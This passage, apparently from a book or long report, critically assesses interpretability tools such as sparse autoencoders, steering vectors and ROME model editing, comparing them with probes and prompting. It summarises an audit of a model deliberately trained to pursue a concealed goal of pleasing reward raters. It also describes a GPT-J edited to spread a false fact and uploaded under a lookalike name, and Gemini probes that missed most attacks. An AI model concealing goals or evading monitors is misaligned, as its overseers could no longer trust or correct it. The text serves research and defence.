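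Some of the labels came with careful tests. One feature activated on a misspelled variable name in Python code, on the same mistake in other programming languages, and on a division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. The researchers noted that this showed only what the feature responded to. When they forced the feature to a high value, the model invented an error message for code that had no errors. With a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output correct code would have produced. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the model's behaviour, although it comes from a few prompts and from values well outside the normal range.

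*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports ratings of the text that activated four features chosen for their clear meanings, and the strongest activations nearly always fitted the label. The evidence was weaker on whether features activate every time their concept appears. The researchers found this harder to measure and did only a basic check. This matters most for a monitor, because a feature that activates only on deception could still miss most of it.

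The SAEs were also incomplete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. About 65 per cent of the largest SAE's features were dead, which left roughly 12 million live ones. The researchers estimated that finding a dedicated feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features. A dangerous but rarely discussed technique might therefore have no feature of its own, although a combination of others could still represent it. The researchers thought that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training Sonnet had, so a search that finds no dangerous feature is poor evidence that the model contains no dangerous knowledge.

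Most people heard about the work through a demonstration. For 24 hours that week, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Sonnet in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend 10 dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison reports that he asked the model for pelican names and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

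The demonstration clearly showed that the feature affected the model's answers. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with instructing the model to pretend to be a bridge. That fairly describes how Anthropic made the change, but not its effects, since the bridge turned up in answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic also didn't test whether a simple instruction would have worked as well. In early 2025, the AxBench benchmark made that kind of comparison, and prompting performed better.

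### Casper's predictions

On 5 May 2024, before the Sonnet paper appeared, Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would accomplish. He was 99 per cent sure that it would ask people to judge whether the text that activated a feature seemed coherent. He thought it was unlikely to accomplish the more practical items, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods.

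By his own count, the paper achieved only the first three of the ten items. Those were the only ones he had considered more likely than not, but he was still disappointed. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each item it achieved and −p for each one it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, which means he had expected slightly more than the three achievements he found.

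Casper praised the experiments but objected to the choice of examples and the lack of baselines. He also began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than a practical interest in safety did. He thought the company's publicity had encouraged false claims, including Andreessen Horowitz's claim about the black-box problem.

Other researchers replied that the firm was responsible for its own claim, since Anthropic had openly listed what remained to be done. They also argued that finding out whether SAEs would work at all on a large model was valuable. Both replies are reasonable, and readers can't determine a publisher's motives from a paper. But neither reply addresses the complaint about baselines. A developer choosing a tool needs to know whether it works better than the alternatives, and the Sonnet paper included little information about that.

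*Scaling Monosemanticity* did include one small comparison. The researchers took the few examples they had used to find certain features, subtracted the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones, and tried to steer with the resulting direction. This failed in most cases, even where steering with the SAE feature worked. Developers can often write or collect hundreds of examples, and the paper acknowledges that its result applies only when they have a handful and that the SAE's advantage might not matter in practice.

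The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* allowed the field another year and counted work by anyone on a model roughly as capable as Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025.

### Ember

Goodfire launched Ember, a service for software developers, in December 2024. Developers could search the labelled SAE features of two open Llama models, see which were active on a text, and turn them up or down to change the model's answers. They no longer had to train their own SAEs, which is expensive. Training Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released free that summer, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

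The public evidence for Ember consisted mainly of Goodfire's own demonstrations and research like Anthropic's. It suggested that many features had sensible labels and that changing some of them had the expected effect, but it didn't show that a customer would get better results with Ember than by writing a prompt or training an ordinary probe.

Goodfire has since put more emphasis on shaping how models train and on reading neurons directly. A customer who built a product around particular SAE features in 2024 would have ended up relying on an approach that its supplier no longer treated as central.

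### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike the training data, such as new jailbreaks. If an SAE separates a model's concepts, a classifier built on a few relevant features should handle such prompts better than one that uses all the raw activations and can pick up accidental patterns.

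The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to about 20 SAE features did well on prompts like its training prompts, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some useful information. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes take little compute and work very well, and their team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

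One task isn't enough to judge a method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. They made the task harder in four ways: providing few training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, and testing on a different kind of text. A sparse autoencoder's ready-made set of concepts ought to help in these conditions.

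Kantamneni and colleagues compared a toolkit of standard classifiers with one that also included probes on SAE features. For each dataset, they picked the classifier from each toolkit that did best on a validation set and measured its accuracy on test data. This made the comparison fair, since choosing the best method on the test data itself would favour the larger toolkit. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement. SAEs had also seemed useful for finding mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in the data, but the researchers got similar results with simple methods.

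The same group had published a more favourable preliminary report a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call their new results "substantially more negative" and warn that reconstruction loss may poorly predict performance on tasks people care about. If so, newer SAEs with lower losses may be no more useful than older ones. Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind project, so the studies weren't fully independent. But both had helped develop SAEs and had little obvious reason to want a negative result.

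### Comparisons with random models and random features

A method can perform worse than a probe and still describe a model correctly, so several researchers tested the descriptions directly, using the same idea as the dead-salmon experiments.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label each feature, then measured how well a language model could use the label to predict which texts would activate the feature. Scores were often similar for the random and trained models.

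The features were not necessarily equally interesting. Just as a probe could read sentiment from a randomised BERT, an SAE can find a feature for the word "file" in a network that has learned nothing. The label "the word *file*" is accurate and gets a high score. Bricken's team recognised this kind of feature as trivial when they saw it in their shuffled model, but a company that looked only at the average score would not have known.

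In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random and trained only the rest. These partly random SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how interpretable their features were, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing a specific behaviour of the model. The trained part could evidently learn enough to do well on these tests, so a high score is weak evidence that the directions match anything in the model.

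They also built artificial data from features they had chosen, so that they could check whether SAEs recovered them. The SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. Real activations may have a structure that suits SAEs better, but this is still the clearest demonstration that a reconstruction can be fairly good while most of the features behind it are wrong. The 65 per cent reported for Sonnet is therefore weak evidence by itself of how many of the SAE's features are the model's own.

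### The case for SAEs

A probe finds only what someone has decided to look for, and supporters of SAEs consider this the main reason to keep using SAEs. When Anthropic's researchers studied a prompt in which Sonnet behaved deceptively, they found an active feature for internal conflict. They hadn't expected it and wouldn't have built a probe for it. Once an SAE has been trained, one or a few prompts are often enough to find the features relevant to a new question.

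*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the distinction in its title explains the negative results. Detecting harmful intent and steering towards a chosen topic both start from a known concept, so researchers can use labelled examples or a prompt instead of an SAE. SAEs should be more useful for suggesting hypotheses, such as which properties of a headline attract readers. A wrong suggestion does little harm, because researchers can test it on new data without the SAE. The argument is persuasive, but Kantamneni and colleagues found misleading patterns with simple methods, which suggests that SAEs should be compared with baselines for discovery too.

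Audits are a more direct test of discovery. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of doing whatever it believed the automated raters used in training would reward, even where the raters were mistaken. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only chat with it failed. SAE features helped, but searching the training data by meaning was also an effective way to find the answer. An auditor with access to the training data would probably want both tools, but the exercise is weak evidence that the SAE was essential.

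Christopher Potts, a computational linguist at Stanford University, defends the field more broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He answers the objection that neural networks are too complicated to understand by arguing that they should be easier to study than living organisms, because they are closed, deterministic systems that humans built. He also gives examples to counter the claim that interpretability never improves anything. Studying how image models responded to their inputs led to a better image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of a copying mechanism in language models influenced the design of alternative architectures.

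Potts has less to say to people who care mainly about safety. He points out that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without any publicly known contribution from interpretability tools. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would fund interpretability as a long-term investment.

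None of his examples involves an SAE, and in August 2024 he warned that researchers were converging on SAEs prematurely, without a record of successes to justify neglecting other methods. His reply is therefore a good reason to keep funding interpretability research, including methods that currently perform worse than baselines, but it gives a company no reason to rely on any particular method.

### The pragmatic turn

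In December 2025, Nanda and other DeepMind researchers applied the lesson of the SAE results to the whole field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They thought attempts to fully reverse-engineer large models had made too little progress, and proposed working backwards from safety problems instead. Researchers would choose a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for a real goal, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. They would try the simplest method first and use a more complicated one only if it did better. They could also spend time on open-ended exploration, as long as they eventually tested their ideas on a task.

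Critics object that this combines two goals, improving scores and understanding the model, and lets the first crowd out the second. A method can achieve either without the other. Work on internals is slow and expensive, and it has to compete with methods that ignore internals. If researchers abandon whatever loses in the short run, they will keep the methods that suit the chosen tasks, and these may be little help with problems that nobody has turned into a task yet. A proxy can also measure the real goal poorly, as reconstruction loss did.

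The criticism is strongest as advice about research. Four years is a short time to reverse-engineer something as complicated as a large language model, and research would suffer if everyone stopped trying. The criticism is much weaker as advice to developers choosing a method for this year's product, because they need one that already beats the alternatives. Barez and colleagues count pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches, so researchers haven't had to choose between them.

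### What early adoption cost

The main harm of the enthusiasm was that it diverted effort from other work. Between May 2024 and March 2025, a large share of the field's attention and computing power went to SAEs, while there was little evidence that they outperformed methods that needed less computation. Casper had asked for that evidence at the start of the period, and producing it didn't require new technology, since linear probes were already a standard tool. A few months of comparisons in 2024 could have redirected much of this effort or shown which uses of SAEs justified it.

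The harm outside research appears to have been small. No developer is publicly known to have released a model because an SAE search found nothing dangerous, or to have dropped a safeguard because of a labelled feature. Anyone who tried Ember on an open model could usually see whether it gave better answers than prompting and stop using it if it didn't. H in the earlier decision rule was low for most of these uses, so trying them early was reasonable. The field also corrected itself quickly. Ten months after the Sonnet paper, before much depended on SAEs, DeepMind's researchers published results that counted against their own work.

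The best-known commercial use came after this correction. In October 2025 Goodfire reported that Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, was using SAE-based probes to detect personal information in messages to its AI agents. Privacy rules kept real customer messages out of the training data, so the developers trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. According to Goodfire, the SAE probes still worked well on the real messages and did much better than a prompted language model of the same size. This test is a sounder basis for adoption than a set of well-labelled features, because it measures performance on the customer's own task. But the report comes from the company that sells the method, and DeepMind had found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones when the data differed from the training data. Another company with the same problem should also train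 a linear probe on the raw activations, which takes little extra work once it has the data, and compare the two on its own messages.

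## Steering and editing models through their internals

If a direction in a model's activations seems to represent honesty, adding more of it should make the model more honest, and if one layer seems to store a fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Early demonstrations of these two methods, steering and editing, were impressive and encouraged broad claims that steering would give developers adjustable control with little compute and no retraining, and that editing would let them correct one fact without changing anything else. These claims are easier to test than a feature's label, because anyone can run the altered model and see what it does.

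### Making a steering vector

The most widely used procedure is *contrastive activation addition*, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested in detail. The researcher collects questions with two possible answers, one that shows the desired behaviour (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). The model reads each question x once with each answer, and the researcher records the activations h at the answer token in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over all n questions:

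v = (1/n) Σ [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

When the model is in use, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. In the three-number model, suppose the activations average 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for answers that stand firm and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for answers that give in. Then v is 0.4, −0.2 and 0. With α = 2, a token with activations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 ends up with 1.1, 0.1 and 0.2. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also supply the direction, in which case nobody has to write pairs of answers.

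Averaging cancels random differences between the answers, such as their topic, but not differences that run through the whole set. If the firm answers are also longer, v will partly represent length, and the formula won't show this.

Steering avoids retraining and takes up no space in the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) want an alternative to prompts partly because a user can write a message that overrides a developer's instructions.

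### Prompts that move the wrong way

Earlier studies had mostly reported the average effect of a vector. Tan and colleagues looked at each prompt separately, on 40 datasets covering traits such as sycophancy and willingness to be corrected. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait, then fitted a line through the seven points. The slope is positive if the vector works on that prompt and negative if it has the opposite of the intended effect.

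The slopes varied widely within every dataset. On several datasets, almost half the prompts had negative slopes, even though the average effect was often positive.

A steering vector's average effect can hide the prompts it moves in the wrong direction. Suppose a vector moves 60 of 100 prompts by +0.5 and the other 40 by −0.3. The mean is (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.3) / 100 = +0.18, which looks like a modest success. A developer who sees only the mean may decide that the vector is too weak and double α. If the effects grow in proportion, the mean rises to +0.36, but the 40 prompts now move by −0.6. The medical chatbot that gives in to patients would then be firmer on average but give in more readily to two patients in five.

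Some of the variation had a trivial cause, the labels on the multiple-choice answers. On some datasets the vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had taken the usual precaution of balancing the labels in the data used to build the vectors. On other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

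They also applied the vectors under changed prompts, such as ones with an added instruction to show or avoid the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effect was weaker on average. Transfer was better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This limitation matters because developers usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

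Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the training data, using 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model. Vectors were more reliable when the differences in activations between paired answers pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Both checks use activations the developer has already collected, so they can rule out a bad vector early with little extra computation. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. He also found that seven ways of phrasing the training prompts produced vectors with different directions but about equal performance, so a vector's success is poor evidence that it is the model's own direction for the trait.

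Multiple-choice questions are a limited test, and both studies used models from 2023 and early 2024. A vector might work better or worse in free conversation, where a small shift at one token can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

### Effects on other behaviour

Five months after the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more carefully on the same model, using 29 SAE features related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the strength of each feature from −20 to 20 and measured the model's general knowledge, its social biases, and its answers to questions about abortion and immigration.

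Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes so far that the model was unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features, which would help a developer choose a strength.

Steering features within the range still had off-target effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while steering the feature for immigration changed it by 3.9. Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a feature doesn't always predict how the feature affects the output.

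Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. Turning up the second feature lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent without reducing accuracy on the bias benchmark. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) also reports that steering reduced social bias, with vectors built from 300 examples for each of eight kinds of bias. Reducing bias may therefore be one of the better uses for steering. But in a small comparison Anthropic ran on the political questions, written instructions had similar main effects and side effects to steering. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences are uncertain, and they advised careful evaluation before anyone deploys a steered model.

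Steering a model towards safer behavior can also make it worse at other tasks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered the small model Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests. The model also refused more safe requests, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. Refusals don't explain the drop in reasoning, because the model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions.

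Developers don't seem to be able to predict such effects by comparing vectors, for example by checking that the vector for politeness is perpendicular to the one for refusal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites research in which making vectors perpendicular failed to stop them interfering, and similarity between vectors predicted the results poorly. It also describes an attempt to forecast side effects before anyone applies the vector, which would be valuable if reliable. For now, developers have to measure behaviours they didn't mean to change, and they can't measure all of them.

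### Steering compared with a prompt

Most developers who want a model to be more polite ask for politeness in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first large comparison of steering with prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, addressed the instruction and was fluent.

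The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any of them is zero. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A perfectly fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question gets 0, so a model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge would do badly.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

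| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was far ahead at steering, and the vector from the standard averaging procedure scored about a quarter as high. The probe's scores are the most relevant to claims about internals, because its direction was among the best for recognising a concept but among the worst for producing it. The distinction between association and intervention would lead us to expect this. Raising the vectors' strength didn't fix any method, because it always made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

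In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion using four models and simple topics such as coffee and chess. Intervening on the models' internals worked for only some topics and models, often made the text less coherent, and did worse than prompting.

One objection is that the comparison favours prompts, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That matters to anyone studying how models represent concepts, but not to a developer who wants the best result from a trained model. A better objection is that automatic labels for SAE features are often wrong or shallow, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the labelling may explain some of the SAEs' poor score.

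Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this second objection. They matched features to the tags people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering then did about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench. Some of the gain may come from easier concepts, since "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels, and prompting also improved on the new labels. Prompting still did better than SAE steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

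### Better steering methods

The more interesting defence is that early steering methods were crude. Heyman and Vandeputte measured what a prompt does to a model's activations by subtracting the activations without the prompt from those with it. The prompt changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a small gate that reads each token's activations and sets the strength for that token:

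h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned numbers. Training makes the steered activations, or the resulting text, resemble what a successful prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method beat earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them, including AxBench.

Five months later, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included this method in the broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models, using 15 measures that include mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On the larger model, one version of the gated method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but lowered the model's other scores by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Every activation steering method that expressed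 the concept more strongly than a prompt also did more damage overall.

The two results are compatible because AxBench penalises side effects only when they make an answer irrelevant or less fluent. A method can therefore rank first on it while making the model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering when a developer wants a very strong effect and accepts the side effects. Their conclusion depends on how they combined the side effects into one number, and a developer who cares only about jailbreaks might rank the methods differently.

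They also tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often appeared as strongly as in English, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would have missed this decline.

Steering may compete better with prompting when the goal is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested goals at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the two finer levels, where prompting worked about as well as it had at the coarsest. This fits the results on bias, where "be more neutral" is a broad request. All these comparisons used small open models, and nobody has published a similar one for a leading commercial model. Newer models tend to follow instructions better, which would make prompting harder for steering to beat. In AxBench,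 prompting improved sharply from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, while difference-in-means steering hardly improved.

### Finding and changing a fact

Model editing rests on a more specific claim about internals. Meng, Bau and colleagues argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that a language model stores facts in identifiable places, and that changing those places changes the facts. Their method is rank-one model editing (ROME).

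They located facts by *causal tracing*, the same noise-and-restore search used to find the layer behind the web assistant's leaked password. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. They then restored the original activations for one token in one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measured how much that token's activations in that layer mattered.

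Across about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original activation at the last token of the subject's name, in a single middle layer, recovered 8.7 of those points. The recovery came mostly from the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers' feed-forward blocks store facts about the subject.

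ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a block as a lookup table. The block turns the subject's name into a list of numbers k, the *key*, and W turns the key into another list, the *value*, which carries information about the subject. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the editor computes the tower's key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

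The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edit always writes the new value. The added part is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

The formula also gives the edit's side effects. For any other key k, the output shifts by s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) times the shift for the Eiffel Tower. If another Paris landmark has s = 0.3, its value moves 30 per cent as far, which may or may not change the answer. ROME uses C to keep s small for common keys, but a single matrix can't keep it at zero for every subject.

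ROME did well on the benchmark that Meng and colleagues built. The edited model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in about 96 per cent of paraphrased prompts. For prompts on related subjects, it still gave the correct fact the higher probability about 75 per cent of the time, close to the unedited model's 78 per cent. After plain fine-tuning, the figure was only about 40 per cent. They describe ROME as a tool for understanding models, not as a practical way to update them on a large scale.

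### Whether the location of a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used tracing to identify where a model seemed to store facts, then used ROME to change those facts by editing the model there. Their success doesn't show that the location mattered, because edits elsewhere might have worked too.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce. Editing methods usually changed layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked outside that range, some in the first three layers and others as late as layers 16 to 20. If location mattered, edits in the usual layers should have failed more often for the facts that peaked elsewhere.

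Hase and colleagues found that how strongly a fact traced to a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed. The choice of layer was a far better predictor, whatever the fact. They then changed the editing task in several ways to bring it closer to what tracing measures. In the most favourable version, tracing helped a little, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

Tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer after the input is damaged, whereas editing requires a layer where a change will override the model's original answer. Many layers meet that requirement because each later layer uses the output of earlier ones. ROME's edits and the tracing effects were both real, but it was a mistake to treat the edits as proof of what tracing had seemed to show.

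Location may still matter for how well an edit holds up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to change. Some edits targeted the components that look up facts about a subject, while others targeted components chosen by their effect on the output, as in causal tracing. The first kind held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the old fact. A more detailed account of the mechanism may therefore help make an edit last, even though causal tracing is a poor guide to where it will work.

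### Side effects and repeated edits

A benchmark question about a neighbouring fact detects only some kinds of damage from an edit. *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier et al., 2023) made the test harder by putting the edited sentence before each unrelated question. After an edit that made a model place the Louvre in Rome, the model could start to connect Barack Obama with Rome. The editing method ROME scored substantially lower on this version for leaving other facts unchanged, so the original test had overstated the edits' precision.

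An edit can also be too narrow, changing one fact but not the facts that follow from it. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, a visitor needs to fly to Italy, and the tower is no longer a short walk from the Seine. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested such consequences with 5,000 edits. Methods that change a model's weights often failed to update the related facts. A baseline that left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt performed best.

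Facts change, so a developer who relied on editing would have to do it repeatedly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied one edit after another with ROME and a successor, MEMIT, which can change thousands of facts at once. The models slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly. The fractions in the formula suggest why gradual damage is likely. For example, if 100 edits each shifted an unrelated subject by 2 per cent of a full edit, all in the same direction, that subject would move twice as far as a deliberate edit would have moved it.

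*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta et al., 2024) traced some of the sudden breakdowns to an inconsistency in ROME's published code, which computed the key in two different ways within the same formula. Once this was corrected, single edits no longer wrecked the model, though gradual damage remained. For roughly two years, researchers had been studying a failure partly caused by a bug, and a company that adopted the code in 2022 would have had the same bug in its system.

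### Scores that overstated success

By 2025, papers on model editing routinely reported success rates close to 100 per cent. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edited models could answer real questions. The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong in standard question-answering datasets, edited the right answers into the model, and let it respond freely. The average success rate was 38.5 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent in earlier evaluations.

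Most of the difference came from a testing method called *teacher forcing*. The tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks at each step whether the model would have predicted the next one. Suppose the correct answer has four tokens and the edited model gets the first one wrong. If it were generating text on its own, it would write a different answer and fail. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct first token, and the model may then predict the other three and score 75 per cent. The tester also stops when the correct answer ends, so a model that gives the new fact and then contradicts it in the same sentence scores 100 per cent.

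Teacher forcing is a normal part of training and makes scoring quick, so using it in testing didn't require any intention to mislead. But when people use an edited model, nobody supplies it with the right answer. When the same researchers made edits one after another, as a developer would have to, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits.

### AlphaEdit and CrispEdit

The best-known repair is AlphaEdit (Fang et al., *AlphaEdit: Null-Space Constrained Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, 2025). It collects the keys for a large sample of facts that should stay the same and allows only changes to the matrix that do not affect its output for those keys. In the formula above, this forces s to zero for everything in the sample. The protection is approximate because real keys have some component in almost every direction, and the method ignores directions where those components are small. Fang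 and colleagues report that adding this step to existing methods improved their performance by more than a third on average, and that AlphaEdit held up through thousands of edits.

The protection covers the sampled facts in the edited layers, but it doesn't make the model apply the new fact to its consequences or understand it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that leading editing methods failed even on simple negated questions. An edited model would give the new answer even when asked what was *not* the case, which suggests that the edit had linked the subject to a word without teaching the model a fact.

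*CrispEdit* (2026) protects general abilities instead of a list of facts. It estimates how much changing the weights in each direction affects the model's performance on ordinary text, then confines the edit to directions that have little effect. Its developers report high edit success with an average loss of ability below 1 per cent on standard benchmarks. They designed the method to prevent edits that score well but harm the model unnoticed, and it is a promising answer to the gradual damage. It still needs independent testing over long sequences of edits, especially since *The Mirage of Model Editing* showed that results depend heavily on how success is measured.

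Both repairs also move away from the original argument for editing. They measure what an edit must leave unchanged, which doesn't require an accurate account of where the model stores the fact. If they succeed, editing will be more useful, but that won't show that causal tracing was right.

### Use outside research

No major developer is publicly known to rely on steering vectors to control a commercial model. Golden Gate Claude was a one-day demonstration. Ember offered steering to customers, but there is no public evidence that many of them built products on it. Braun says unreliable effects and poor generalisation hold back wider adoption. Laboratories do use steering to examine models before release, because it lets them change a model's behaviour without a prompt that would reveal what they are looking for.

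Editing has been used even less. No company is publicly known to use ROME or its successors to correct facts in a deployed model. Developers can usually put the new fact in the prompt or have the model look it up, and both methods are easy to check and reverse. Developers therefore adopted editing very little early on, despite the many papers on it and published success rates that seemed to justify its use.

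In the best-known use of ROME outside the research literature, the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J in July 2023 to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The company did this as a warning, and uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent, so a user who ran that benchmark before adopting the model would have found nothing wrong.

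## Monitors, release decisions and training signals built on model internals

Developers have found more commercial use for reading a model's activations than for changing them. Google runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini. Since 2025 Anthropic has included evidence about model internals in its system cards, the reports on tests and risks that it publishes with new models. Goodfire wants to use such evidence to train models. An error in any of these uses can have serious consequences.

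### Probes on Gemini

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that a linear probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly, even when the prompts were unlike its training data. Less than a year later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reported that a linear probe missed 99 per cent of the attacks in one test because the prompts differed in length from those in the earlier study.

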